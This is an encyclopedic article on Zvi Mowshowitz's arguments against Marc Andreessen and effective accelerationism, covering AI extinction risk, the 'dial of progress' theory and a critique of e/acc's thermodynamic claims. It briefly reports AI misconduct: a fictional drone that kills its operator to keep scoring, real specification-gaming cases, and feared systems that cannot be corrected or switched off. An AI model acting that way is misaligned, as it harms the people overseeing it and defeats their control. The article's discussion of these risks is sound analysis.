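# Zvi Mowshowitz's rebuttals of effective accelerationism, Marc Andreessen and Beff Jezos

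## The people and the dispute

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, covers artificial intelligence weekly. Since 2023 he has used it to argue with two men who want the world to build AI as fast as it can. Marc Andreessen is an investor who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Guillaume Verdon is a physicist who posts online as "Beff Jezos" and co-founded effective accelerationism, a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its followers want people to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. They shorten the name to e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack" according to Fortune (2023).

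Like Andreessen and Jezos, Mowshowitz thinks the United States builds too little, and he would like most technologies to arrive sooner. He makes an exception for AI because he thinks it could kill everyone.

### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future, and in this dispute the possible cause is AI. *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since 2005, starts from the leading AI companies' stated aim of building systems general enough to do anything a human can do. Such systems might come to outdo people at planning, persuasion and engineering. If their goals differed from what their makers intended, and nobody could correct them or switch them off, people would no longer decide what happened next and might not survive. Engineers usually learn from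 accidents, but nobody would be left to learn from one that killed everyone.

People inside the industry share the worry. In May 2023 leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, warning of the "risk of extinction from AI". Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute had called for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic essay on e/acc by Nadia Asparouhova in The New Atlantis, presents accelerationists as reacting to these appeals. In its account, technologists had begun asking for limits on their own work before it had done any demonstrable harm.

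### Mowshowitz and his newsletter

Mowshowitz has a mathematics degree from Columbia and became known as a professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. He was elected to its Hall of Fame in 2007. He also worked at the trading firm Jane Street and ran MetaMed, a medical research company that closed in 2015.

Mowshowitz mainly publishes a long, numbered weekly issue. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) opens with a few paragraphs on the week's news, followed by a table of contents with a one-line joke or verdict beside each heading. The first two headings cover what language models are and aren't useful for, and later ones include benchmarks, deepfakes, copyright, hacking and jobs. Many headings recur, and under them he quotes and answers what people wrote that week. Two of the regular ones bear directly on this dispute. In *AI #156 Part 2*, they are "People Are Worried About AI Killing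 Everyone" and "Other People Are Not Worried About AI Killing Everyone", and the second has an entry for Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

Topics too big for the weekly issue get posts of their own. The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, a 2026 podcast interview, puts Mowshowitz's output at five or more long posts a week and calls the newsletter "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle". He slowed down for a while that year. In *AI #170*, he told readers that he had another project, that AI news was in a relative lull, and that he would decide in July whether to resume posting every weekday. The newsletter was still appearing in late November, when he thanked readers for trusting him "to curate and bring this information to you" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*). A week later he complained of being back on a seven-day schedule and still behind (Mowshowitz,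 2026, *AI #197*).

Most of Mowshowitz's rebuttals are replies written within days, sometimes to a single tweet, and they appear in his weekly newsletter alongside product reviews and jokes. Their tone varies with how annoyed he was that week. He has also set out his case against e/acc at length a few times.

### Where he stands

Mowshowitz wants faster progress almost everywhere, including in housing, energy and medicine. The best evidence is Balsa Research, a small think tank he founded to look for badly neglected policy failures in the United States. 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, a long interview, goes through its three targets: the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between American ports for American-built, American-owned ships; the National Environmental Policy Act, whose reviews can hold up construction for years; and the rules that restrict new housing.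 Each is a way government slows down people who want to build. He also links this work to AI, because he thinks people with prosperity and decent housing have more attention to spare for existential risk.

In December 2023, after the investor Vinod Khosla attacked people who worry about AI, Mowshowitz answered that he and nearly everyone else with that worry were around the 99th percentile of support for nuclear power and for most other things people could build. He offered no survey to support the claim about others, but his claim about himself is easy to believe, given what he set up Balsa to do.

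In the 80,000 Hours interview, Mowshowitz told listeners who share his fears about AI not to take jobs that advance the most capable models, even to gain experience or influence. He thought this advice applied to few people, hundreds or perhaps the low thousands. He thought safety work inside a lab could be reasonable, and so could building products with AI almost anywhere else. He called himself a moderate on the question because others he respects would have nothing to do with the labs.

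Mowshowitz had not joined Pause AI, a campaign to halt frontier AI development, and he put the chance of a general pause within six months at "epsilon", meaning close to zero. But he would have welcomed a pause, and he defended the campaigners. He argued that governments in a crisis turn to blunt measures that have already been proposed, so somebody has to work out the mechanics of a pause before anyone needs it.

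Asked for the best case against slowing down AI development, Mowshowitz said that a responsible lab with a large lead might use it well, whereas a close race pushes everyone to cut corners. He added that delay can build up an "overhang", a stock of unused computing power and ideas that lets progress jump suddenly once work resumes. He gave that argument some weight but still rejected the conclusion.

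Accelerationists use "doomer" as a dismissive name for anyone who thinks AI may well kill everyone. Mowshowitz does think this, but he doesn't think the outcome is settled. In *AI #196* he gave thanks that people are not dead yet, "nor do we yet seem doomed".

The two sides are near-allies, which narrows what they can usefully argue about. Mowshowitz already believes that technology has made people richer and healthier, so more evidence of that will not change his mind. His opponents need to explain why AI should follow the pattern of earlier technologies when it might replace the people who are supposed to benefit. They also cannot dismiss him as someone who dislikes progress. He has said that the quarrel saddens him because he agrees with many accelerationists on most important matters outside AI and thinks those causes need their voices.

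### Andreessen

Andreessen co-created Mosaic, an early web browser, while at the University of Illinois. It became the foundation of Netscape, one of the best-known internet companies of the 1990s. He is now equally well known for his essays. Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* calls three of them seminal: *Why Software Is Eating the World*, *It's Time to Build* and *Why AI Will Save the World*. His firm invests in AI companies and lobbies on how governments regulate them, so he has money at stake in the dispute.

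diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a rough transcript of a Twitter audio discussion in early 2023, records how Andreessen ("pmarca") came to e/acc. Speaking with the movement's founders, he called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist". He said that most accelerationists of the left or right want to speed things up in order to break them, whereas he wanted growth for its own benefits, because the trouble since the 1970s had been stagnation. He asked whether that counted as e/acc, and Verdon told him he had "nailed it".

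Andreessen later named Beff Jezos a "patron saint" of techno-optimism, according to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*. "Decel" is short for "decelerationist", the movement's insult for anyone who wants AI slowed or regulated.

### Verdon and the start of e/acc

Verdon, a Canadian, studied at McGill and Waterloo. At Google, he contributed to software for running machine learning on quantum computers. He then founded Extropic, a start-up that designs physics-based computing hardware for AI. Like Andreessen, he stands to gain if the AI industry grows.

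Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began as a joke about effective altruism, by its founders' own account. In the transcript on diyhpl.us, Verdon and a pseudonymous friend, bayeslord, describe a handful of accounts talking in Twitter audio rooms, sometimes at three or four in the morning with five or ten people listening. The group liked to mock effective altruists, whose movement uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good and had taken up AI risk as one of its main causes. They decided to "troll them a bit", and one of the group made the new name by replacing "altruism" with "accelerationism". Know Your Meme traces the first posts to 31 May and 1 June 2022, including one that announces a new philosophy invented "with the boys".

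The joke had more serious motives behind it. Verdon said that talented friends had grown depressed about the future from reading too much about AI doom, and that he wanted to spread "a viral ideology of positivity". Bayeslord's worry was political and went back to a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on what a civilisation might have to do about dangerous inventions. Bayeslord said, in an admittedly very loose paraphrase, that Bostrom's remedy was worldwide surveillance and a world government. The pandemic then made that kind of control seem less far-fetched. The movement has feared central control ever since, which accounts for much of its hostility to AI regulation.

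The word "accelerationism" predates effective accelerationism and goes back to theorists who thought that capitalism transforms society by its own momentum and who wanted to push the process further. The British philosopher Nick Land is the best known of them, and by the late 2010s Twitter had left-wing, right-wing and "unconditional" camps of accelerationists. In a footnote to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. They added a cheerful mood and an argument from physics to the older accelerationism.

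The label spread quickly among people who had never read Land. Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, took an interest, as did several other founders and investors, and some put "e/acc" in their online profiles. The New Atlantis concedes that the movement is clearer about what it opposes than what it wants, and reports that both of its founders say they support work on aligning AI with human welfare. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, by the technology critic Molly White, criticizes both effective accelerationists and effective altruists, and points out that the altruists also want AI developed, but more slowly.

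### The unmasking

Hardly anyone knew who Beff Jezos was for a year and a half, until Forbes identified him as Verdon on 1 December 2023. Its reporter, Emily Baker-White, had matched Jezos's voice in recordings to Verdon's, and a media forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver confirmed the match. Forbes said that naming him was in the public interest. Pirate Wires (2023), a publication sympathetic to Verdon, attacked that reasoning the next day and said that he had given Forbes an interview only under extreme distress.

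Some of the angriest reactions came from Verdon's opponents. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and has also had a journalist expose his name, disagrees with Verdon about AI. He still promised, in the blog's *Open Thread 305*, not to link to Forbes for at least a year and never to give its journalists an interview. Mowshowitz also condemned Forbes, in the first lines of a long post about the affair. He saw nothing wrong with arguing under a pseudonym that has built up its own reputation, and he said this applied even to someone whose policies might kill you and everyone you love.

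Mowshowitz spent the rest of that post attacking Verdon, whom he accused of favouring a course that Verdon himself expects would probably end humanity, and of calling that outcome good. He added that most people who use the e/acc label do not believe this, and guessed from surveys that around 15% do. The charge goes further than the founding notes. In them, Jezos and bayeslord profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and count Verdon among the "post-humanists", but they do not predict that people will die.

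Verdon confirmed his identity, declared victory and began promoting Extropic. Mowshowitz thought this was exactly the right move. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered Verdon a debate, which he declined, but he then said he would debate Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company. a16z has also hosted Verdon on its show, in a debate with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

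### The main texts

- **6 June 2023:** Andreessen publishes *Why AI Will Save the World*. It runs to nearly 7,000 words, according to Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*.
- **June 2023:** Mowshowitz replies with *The Dial of Progress*.
- **16 October 2023:** Andreessen publishes *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, at 5,221 words by the count in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023).
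- **November 2023:** Buterin publishes *My techno-optimism*, which proposes d/acc, an alternative that speeds up defensive and decentralising technologies first.
- **December 2023:** Mowshowitz publishes his post on Verdon and the unmasking, and on 13 December an article in Vox on the fight over AI safety.
- **29 December 2023:** Verdon explains e/acc under his own name on Lex Fridman's podcast.
- **April 2025:** 404 Media looks back on what the accelerationists got for their political support.
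- **December 2025:** a16z proposes a federal framework for AI law, and Mowshowitz answers it in his weekly issue.
- **2026:** Mowshowitz's weekly issues continue into December.

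## Andreessen's essays and the dial of progress

Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023 in response to what he called a "hysterical freakout" in Washington. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023) quotes the remark from Andreessen's interview with Ben Thompson of Stratechery, who broadly agrees with him about AI. Mowshowitz drafted a detailed reply within two days, then deleted it. He instead published a theory of why a clever man would argue so badly, which does not establish how bad the arguments are.

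### What Andreessen argued in June 2023

Andreessen (2023) argues in *Why AI Will Save the World* that smarter people do better at nearly everything and that human intelligence has raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. He says AI would give everyone more of it, with an endlessly patient tutor for every child, a collaborator for every scientist, and an adviser for every chief executive and government official. He expects faster growth in productivity and wages, new medicines and a golden age for the arts. He also expects fewer deaths in war, because commanders make terrible decisions under pressure and AI would help them make better ones. He concludes that developing AI is "a moral obligation".

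The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, objected that countries at war often want to kill many people, and that advanced AI would help them do it. He also complained that Andreessen credits intelligence for science and medicine but doesn't mention weapons.

Andreessen then takes up five fears about AI. He rejects four: that it will kill everyone, that it will ruin society with hateful or false output, that it will take all the jobs, and that its owners will keep the gains. He accepts the fifth, that AI will help bad people do bad things, but thinks criminal law and AI-powered defences can deal with it. Near the end of the essay, he says the greatest risk is that China will come to dominate AI and spread its methods of controlling people.

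Andreessen argues that AI won't wipe out humanity because, unlike animals, it hasn't gone through billions of years of evolution that prepared it to fight for survival. He describes AI as mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He calls the idea that it will decide to kill us "a profound category error", and says it won't come alive "any more than your toaster will".

The weak step in Andreessen's argument is the assumption that only living things can have goals. A chess program is not alive and feels nothing about winning, but it will still take your queen if that helps it win. A machine can be dangerous in the same way if it pursues an objective in ways its makers did not foresee. Jacobs pointed out that Andreessen changed his description of AI to suit the argument, calling it infinitely compassionate and then, a few pages later, only code. If an AI tutor can behave compassionately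 without feeling anything, a machine can behave as though it wants something.

Andreessen also calls the fear unscientific. He asks, "What is the testable hypothesis?" and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. He says that worried people mostly answer that he can't prove it won't happen. These are good questions, and people who want governments to restrict AI should be able to name results that would reassure them. But Andreessen has the same problem, since he opens by saying that AI will not destroy the world and names no result that would change his mind. The decisive experiment would also be too dangerous to run, because it could destroy the world.

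Much of the rest of the essay is about the motives of people who call for AI regulation. Andreessen borrows a story economists tell about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which had two groups of supporters. Baptists sincerely believed that drink was destroying society, while bootleggers made fortunes once the law shut down their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists of AI truly believe in the danger, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Its supporters presented it as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks grew much larger after it passed.

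Andreessen offers three explanations for the believers in AI risk, whom he calls "Baptists". He says that some scientists claim to have built something terrible because it makes their work sound important, that other people are paid to worry, and that the movement has become an apocalypse cult like many others in California. He concedes that Baptists are sometimes right and that exposing people's motives is not enough.

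### The reply Mowshowitz deleted

In *AI #15*, Mowshowitz (2023) called the essay's arguments "remarkably and puzzlingly poor given the author". He wrote detailed responses to it and to another recent post, by the economist Tyler Cowen, but discarded both responses because he decided that answering the arguments was "completely missing the point". He did relay Twitter user Paul Crowley's word for Andreessen's method, "Bulverism", which is C. S. Lewis's term for skipping over an argument and speculating about why someone makes it.

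The charge is about half right. Andreessen spends much longer on cults and salaries than on his claim that AI cannot have goals, but he does give a reason for it that someone could answer. Readers have to infer what Mowshowitz thought of the individual claims that week from the rest of *AI #15*, where he was writing about other people.

Mowshowitz comes closest to an answer about goals when he discusses a false news story. Vice had reported that a simulated US Air Force drone, which earned points for destroying its target, had killed the operator who kept calling it off. The colonel who had told the story then said it was a thought experiment and nobody had run the simulation. Mowshowitz thought people, including himself, should have been more suspicious. But he also thought such behaviour was "totally within established expectations" for a drone whose rewards encouraged it and whose operator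 could only veto a strike. The drone in the story kills because it has a badly chosen reward and a way to reach the operator, not because it has a will to live. Mowshowitz also pointed readers to better evidence than the drone story, Victoria Krakovna's collection of real cases in which AI systems satisfied the letter of their instructions in ways their designers had not intended.

The same issue includes an objection to Andreessen's remark about evolution. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had argued in Time that competition among AI systems could favour selfish ones, much as it does among animals. Mowshowitz put it more simply, saying that if you want to stick around, you should beware when something fitter than you arrives. AI's lack of an evolutionary past is not much comfort if companies keep copying and improving whichever system competes best.

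*AI #15* is more mixed on motives. Mowshowitz agreed with a Twitter user called Janus that the roughly 300 people then working on existential risk were sincere and could have made far more money in technology or finance. This is a decent answer to the claim that they worry for the salary. But when he discussed why people at the AI labs keep building something they say might kill everyone, he added "I wanted the money" to the list of possible reasons. He also took the bootleggers seriously. The researcher David Krueger feared that regulation would serve only the big companies, because nobody knew how to write a rule that reduced the real danger, and Mowshowitz said people quickly needed to work out how to write one.

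Mowshowitz had the least to offer on the danger zone. Crowley had asked people what they would need to see in tomorrow's news to think that AI seemed to have agency. Mowshowitz found almost all of the answers poor, which was roughly Andreessen's complaint.

### One dial

*The Dial of Progress* followed later that month. Mowshowitz begins by saying that Andreessen and Cowen are both highly intelligent and mean well, which is why their arguments puzzle him. Cowen had called the one-sentence statement on extinction risk a mistake from nearly every point of view, and Mowshowitz could not make sense of his reasons. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, had also sided with Andreessen. Its post *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) quoted Andreessen's passage on criminals and terrorists and recommended the full essay.

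Mowshowitz theorises that both men think the public cannot handle nuance. He suggests that they see society as having one dial, which sets how much people may do without permission, whether they are building houses, power stations or AI. People prosper if they turn it up, and their civilisation dies if they turn it down far enough. Ideally they would turn it up and make a narrow exception for whatever might cause extinction, but politics would garble the exception. The public would hear "Boo Progress", and officials would write rules that favoured established companies, made AI less useful and did nothing about the danger. Other industries would suffer too. On this view, a supporter of progress should cheer for all of it as loudly as possible, and raise the risk of extinction only in private with people who can do something about it.

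This would explain the bad arguments, since people who think this way ask which way an argument pushes the dial and care little whether it is true. Mowshowitz calls this using "arguments as soldiers". He sympathises with the people who do it but asks them to stop, because he thinks no one will survive without carefully worked-out solutions.

Mowshowitz's main example is Covid. Governments could have weighed each measure separately, but he recalls that most people wanted either more restrictions or fewer and fought over that. In March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson proposed letting small groups infect themselves deliberately and then isolate. Cowen labelled this the approach of the Netherlands, which had a weak lockdown. When Hanson objected that this was not what he had proposed, Cowen replied that "Only a very blunt set of messages can be sent". This exchange is the best evidence in the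 post because Cowen states the one-dial view in his own words, three years before the quarrel over AI. Mowshowitz has no comparable statement from Andreessen.

Mowshowitz also finds exceptions in the response to Covid. People gradually became more sensible about masks, surfaces, meeting outdoors and singing, and he credits those who kept asking for the sensible version of each rule. He then imagines someone discovering that the virus is 50% likely to mutate into a threat to all of humanity unless the world suppresses it. Hardly anyone believes this person, and slightly stricter rules would make almost no difference. Mowshowitz asks what the person should do and answers only "Good question."

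Mowshowitz thinks the dial "somewhat exists". If he controlled it, he would turn it all the way up, including for AI, although he accepts that this might get everyone killed. As with his work on housing, he thinks prosperous people would make better decisions about AI and feel less need to bet everything on it. If AI had a separate dial, he would turn up everything else, and he expects Cowen and Andreessen would then feel less pressure to keep AI at full speed.

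If there is only one dial of progress, Mowshowitz and Andreessen would turn it the same way. They disagree about whether politicians could ever treat AI separately from other technologies.

### The trades on offer

The post ends with an offer. Mowshowitz says that each side currently sees the other as betraying a shared cause, and he suggests some bargains:

- **Honest discussion.** Both sides would drop the slogans and work out together how far the one-dial theory is true. If it is true, he reasons, most people will ignore the discussion anyway, so it can do little harm.
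- **Quieter campaigning.** People worried about extinction would concentrate on private, targeted efforts, and their opponents would support these privately with AI labs and government officials.
- **Money for safety.** Worried people would ask less often for a slowdown and more often for equal investment in solutions. He cites Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that work on preventing catastrophe should match, dollar for dollar, the work on making AI more capable.
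- **Other causes.** Worried people would campaign harder for housing, energy, immigration and medicine. In exchange, advocates of progress would move their attention there too. Cowen had said that he was tired of talking about extinction, and Mowshowitz invited him to stop doing so in public.

The last is the easiest, since Mowshowitz already campaigns for housing and only asks the others to leave one subject alone. The private campaigning is harder to arrange, because nobody can make an agreement on behalf of either side. One reader pointed out that a mass movement against AI might appear whether or not the people who study the risk wanted it, and that mass movements make such bargains more difficult. A promise from Mowshowitz to campaign privately would not bind the movement's members.

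### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Four months later Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which fits the theory very well. He writes that societies, "like sharks, grow or die", and finds only three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can keep growth going forever, because populations are falling across the developed world and resources have physical and political limits. He also says that more technology can solve any material problem. His examples include electric lighting, vaccines and the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poor countries from the 1960s.

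Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver". He argues that it could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Part of this is plainly right, because if a treatment arrives five years late, people die in those five years. Axios thought the passage on saving lives would have made a powerful argument if Andreessen had stopped there.

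Andreessen doesn't give enough support for calling delay "murder". Delay increases total deaths only if faster AI would save more people than it kills, which is what the two sides disagree about. Someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity could use the same reasoning to call acceleration murder. In June Mowshowitz had assumed that even believers in the dial would grant that "Progress is no use if you are dead". On this point the manifesto declares, without argument, that people are and always will be the masters of technology.

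In June, Andreessen had argued that if machines did all existing work, prices would collapse, people would spend their savings on new things, and entrepreneurs would hire people and AI to make them. He did not explain why anyone would hire the people. In the manifesto he adds an explanation based on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying some things from others, because their own time is scarce. He says this guarantees high employment in a free market. But it does not guarantee a wage that anyone could live on, and people gain less from the trade as machine labour becomes less scarce. Mowshowitz had written in *AI #15* that he expected AI to end up doing most of the jobs it could do.

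Andreessen then names his enemies, which he describes as bad ideas, not bad people. He says that a "mass demoralization campaign" has gone on for sixty years under various names. He lists "existential risk" first, and others include "sustainability", "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He is especially angry at the Precautionary Principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they have good reason to think it safe, and he blames it for holding back nuclear power.

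The list is odd unless you think of progress as a single dial. A company's environmental policy has little in common with human extinction, except that people cite both as reasons to slow something down. The list also doesn't account for Mowshowitz's position, since he wants the nuclear power stations built but also worries about extinction.

### Testing the theory

Mowshowitz's theory of why Andreessen argues badly does not show that Andreessen is wrong about AI. Mowshowitz had relayed the complaint that Andreessen speculated about his opponents' motives, and he then wrote a long post speculating about Andreessen's. He did it far more kindly, and said that he wanted to know if he had misunderstood.

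The dial theory may also be wrong. A reader of Zvi's Substack thought it more likely that Cowen, and especially Andreessen, were doing "normal motivated reasoning", meaning that they had settled on a conclusion long before they looked at the arguments in detail. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't require Andreessen to choose his words for their effect on the public, and it fits with his firm investing in AI. The manifesto is consistent with both explanations, because Andreessen would have written it the same way if he believed every word.

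Another reader pointed out that Cowen can be nuanced about immigration and the powers of government. Someone replied that the theory had never ruled out all nuance. That may be true, but then it is hard to say what Cowen could write that would count against the theory. Andreessen had made the same complaint about AI risk.

Hanson does not fit the theory well either, because he is not hiding a worry about AI for tactical reasons. He wants the dial at maximum and says openly that he expects machines to replace biological humans. Mowshowitz first described this as expecting human extinction. Hanson objected in the comments, asking whether our ancestors of a million years ago are "extinct" because we differ from them, and Mowshowitz changed the wording. Hanson sees the machines as our descendants, so Mowshowitz would need an argument about values to answer him.

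Several readers doubted that there is only one dial. One wrote on Mowshowitz's Substack that most people already want governments to regulate superweapons, but don't think of them as "progress". Mowshowitz himself had given a good example in *AI #15* of the public accepting two kinds of AI to different degrees in the same year. He complained that society treats self-driving cars as far more dangerous than they are, but said it had tolerated more bad output from chatbots than he expected.

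If there are many dials, the best reason for refusing to discuss AI separately disappears, but it does not follow that anyone should turn AI down. Another commenter used the idea of separate dials to argue that governments should leave AI alone, because one person with a computer can still advance it, while progress in the physical world needs so much coordination that it is largely a lost cause. To answer this, Mowshowitz has to argue that AI is dangerous, which the dial metaphor does not show.

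In *AI #15*, Mowshowitz quotes Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, complaining that the debate over AI regulation begs the question. One side claims that AI has special properties that defeat the usual libertarian objections, and the other side just repeats them. Hanson defended the second group as people who know how often regulation goes wrong and hesitate to make an exception. Mowshowitz replied that many supporters of AI regulation also accept the general case against regulating and are arguing for an exception with that in mind.

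Yglesias separately pointed out that technology can be good on balance without each technology being good. For example, the benefits of vaccines and electric light are very little evidence about the effects of nerve gas. This is a stronger objection to the manifesto than the dial is, because it doesn't require guessing what Andreessen privately thinks. Andreessen had conceded in June 2023 that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, so the historical record alone cannot show that AI is safe. He needs a reason specific to AI, and the main one he gives is that it isn't alive. Yglesias's point does not show that AI is dangerous either. Mowshowitz still had to argue for that, and he had deleted the replies that might have made that case that month.

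## Verdon's argument from thermodynamics

While Andreessen argues mostly from the history of technology, Verdon starts with the origin of life and claims that physics favours growth. If he were right, trying to slow AI down would probably be futile.

### The founding notes

Jezos and bayeslord set out the argument in July 2022, in point-form notes that they describe as "quickly put together". It depends on two terms from physics. Free energy is the energy in a system that is available to do work, like the energy in sunlight or sugar. Entropy measures, roughly, how far energy has spread out and stopped being useful. The argument goes like this:

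1. Matter with a supply of energy rearranges itself to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. Jezos and bayeslord call this "dissipative adaptation", credit the physicist Jeremy England, and conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does more of it.
2. Living things capture free energy, and more living things capture more of it, so life copies itself.
3. Intelligence speeds this up, because it lets living things spot patterns that lead to resources.
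4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Markets direct resources to the ones most useful to civilisation, which makes capitalism a form of intelligence too.
5. People should help this process along. The movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations that extract more free energy.

Jezos and bayeslord base their case against regulation on a separate scientific idea, Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In their version, a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. They argue that regulators reduce variety and so slow adaptation. They add that an economy is too complicated for any central authority to model well enough to steer.

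The point about central authorities is a good one, but economists were making it long before e/acc, and it doesn't need thermodynamics. The argument from variety doesn't cover the case Mowshowitz worries about, in which a single experiment could kill everyone. Selection improves a population because the failures die out and the others carry on, and in that case there would be no others.

### England's inequality

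England's work on self-replication starts from a relation between heat and reversibility. A process that gives off a lot of heat is very unlikely to run backwards:

$$\frac{P(\text{forward})}{P(\text{reverse})} = e^{Q/k_BT}$$

Here $Q$ is the heat released, $T$ is the temperature of the surroundings, and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) applied this to one bacterium becoming two. In the reverse process, one of the two bacteria would turn back into the food it grew from.

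Over a short time $dt$, each replicator has a chance $g\,dt$ of copying itself and a chance $\delta\,dt$ of turning back into its ingredients. Putting these into the relation, and averaging over all the ways the atoms could be arranged, gives the inequality in the published version, England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*:

$$\Delta s_{\text{tot}} \ge \ln\frac{g}{\delta}$$

The left side is the total entropy produced in the replicator and its surroundings when it makes one copy. On the right, $g$ is the rate at which each replicator copies itself and $\delta$ is the rate at which each one reverts to exactly the ingredients that went into it. A replicator that copies itself quickly and rarely reverts must produce more entropy. The review *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) rearranges the formula to give a maximum growth rate,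 which increases with the heat released and decreases with the replicator's durability.

England calculated that a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and lasts about four years must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole. The real reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts for about 30 million years, so the same reaction would need to release at least 16, and by this reckoning DNA couldn't copy itself that way. He also estimated that *E. coli* bacteria give off less than three times the minimum heat. MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow* gives the later figure as at most about six times the minimum.

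The inequality sets a minimum on the entropy that copying must produce, but it doesn't imply that whatever produces the most entropy will make the most copies. An electric heater, for example, turns nearly all the free energy it receives into heat and makes no copies of itself.

Even the minimum is in doubt, because Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that no replicator can both copy itself and revert to its ingredients in the way the formula assumes. Suppose a molecule X uses up an ingredient A to make a second X. The exact reverse needs two Xs to meet, so its rate grows with the square of their number, whereas England's $\delta$ is a constant rate at which each X reverts on its own. If Xs mostly reverted on their own, thermodynamics would require new ones to form mostly from A without a parent, which wouldn't be replication.

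Real replicators usually decay into waste, a separate process from copying, so Kolchinsky sees no reason for a universal law to connect the two rates. When he uses the actual death rate of *E. coli*, the formula gives a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy per division, whereas England estimates that a dividing cell produces 330 billion. That minimum is less than the entropy a cell produces by breaking down one molecule of ATP, its everyday fuel.

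### Dissipative adaptation

The e/acc notes lean more heavily on a later paper, and this one does discuss which arrangements of matter are likely to appear. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider a system that starts in state I, while some outside force keeps pushing energy into it, and could end up in state II or state III. They compare the chances like this:

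$$\ln\frac{P(\text{II})}{P(\text{III})} = \Delta\ln\Omega + \ln\frac{P_{\text{rev}}(\text{II})}{P_{\text{rev}}(\text{III})} + \Delta\Psi - \Delta\Phi$$

- **$\Omega$** counts the microscopic arrangements that belong to a state. Disordered states have more of them, so this term favours disorder.
- **$P_{\text{rev}}$** is the chance of going back the way the system came. It stands for how easy a state is to reach, because a high barrier blocks travel in both directions.
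- **$\Psi$** is the average heat given off on the way to a state. This is the part that e/acc relies on.
- **$\Phi$** corrects for how much that heat varies from one path to another. A state loses ground if the system reaches it by giving off heat unreliably.

If two states are equally disordered and equally easy to reach, the system is more likely to end up in the one whose formation reliably gives off more heat. Perunov and colleagues illustrate this with a particle in the middle of three slots separated by equal barriers. Undisturbed, it is equally likely to hop left or right. They then raise and lower the energy of the left slot and its barrier together, so that hopping back stays equally hard from either side. The particle now hops left more often, and only those hops give off heat.

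The e/acc notes badly overstate this interesting result. The other terms can easily outweigh $\Psi$, but Jezos and bayeslord write as though $\Psi$ decided the outcome. Perunov and colleagues warn that a path with the highest average dissipation need not lead to a likely outcome. Much of the heat in such a system also comes from matter cycling through the same states. England (2015), quoted by a reader in the comments on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, says that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". He concludes that nobody can assume dissipation always increases over time.

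### From a test tube to the universe

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a long post on the forum LessWrong, accepts England's mathematics but rejects e/acc's use of it. The mathematics describes systems that exchange heat with their surroundings and receive energy from an outside force. This includes the Earth, which receives energy from the Sun. As far as anyone knows, there is nothing outside the universe to supply it with energy, so the theory doesn't cover the universe as a whole or its "will".

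The theory also predicts very little about planets. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives roughly as much sunlight in total, and it turns that light into heat without any life. To work out whether life will appear on a planet, you need the terms for disorder and ease of access, and to get those you have to study the planet's chemistry in detail, as you would without the theory.

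Life is also a poor way to make entropy. The post describes a hypothetical civilisation that uses all the energy of the Milky Way and one day saves an inhabited system by preventing two black holes, each three times the mass of the Sun, from merging. That rescue would prevent more entropy than the civilisation produces in three trillion years, so if the universe's purpose were to produce entropy, letting the black holes merge would serve it better.

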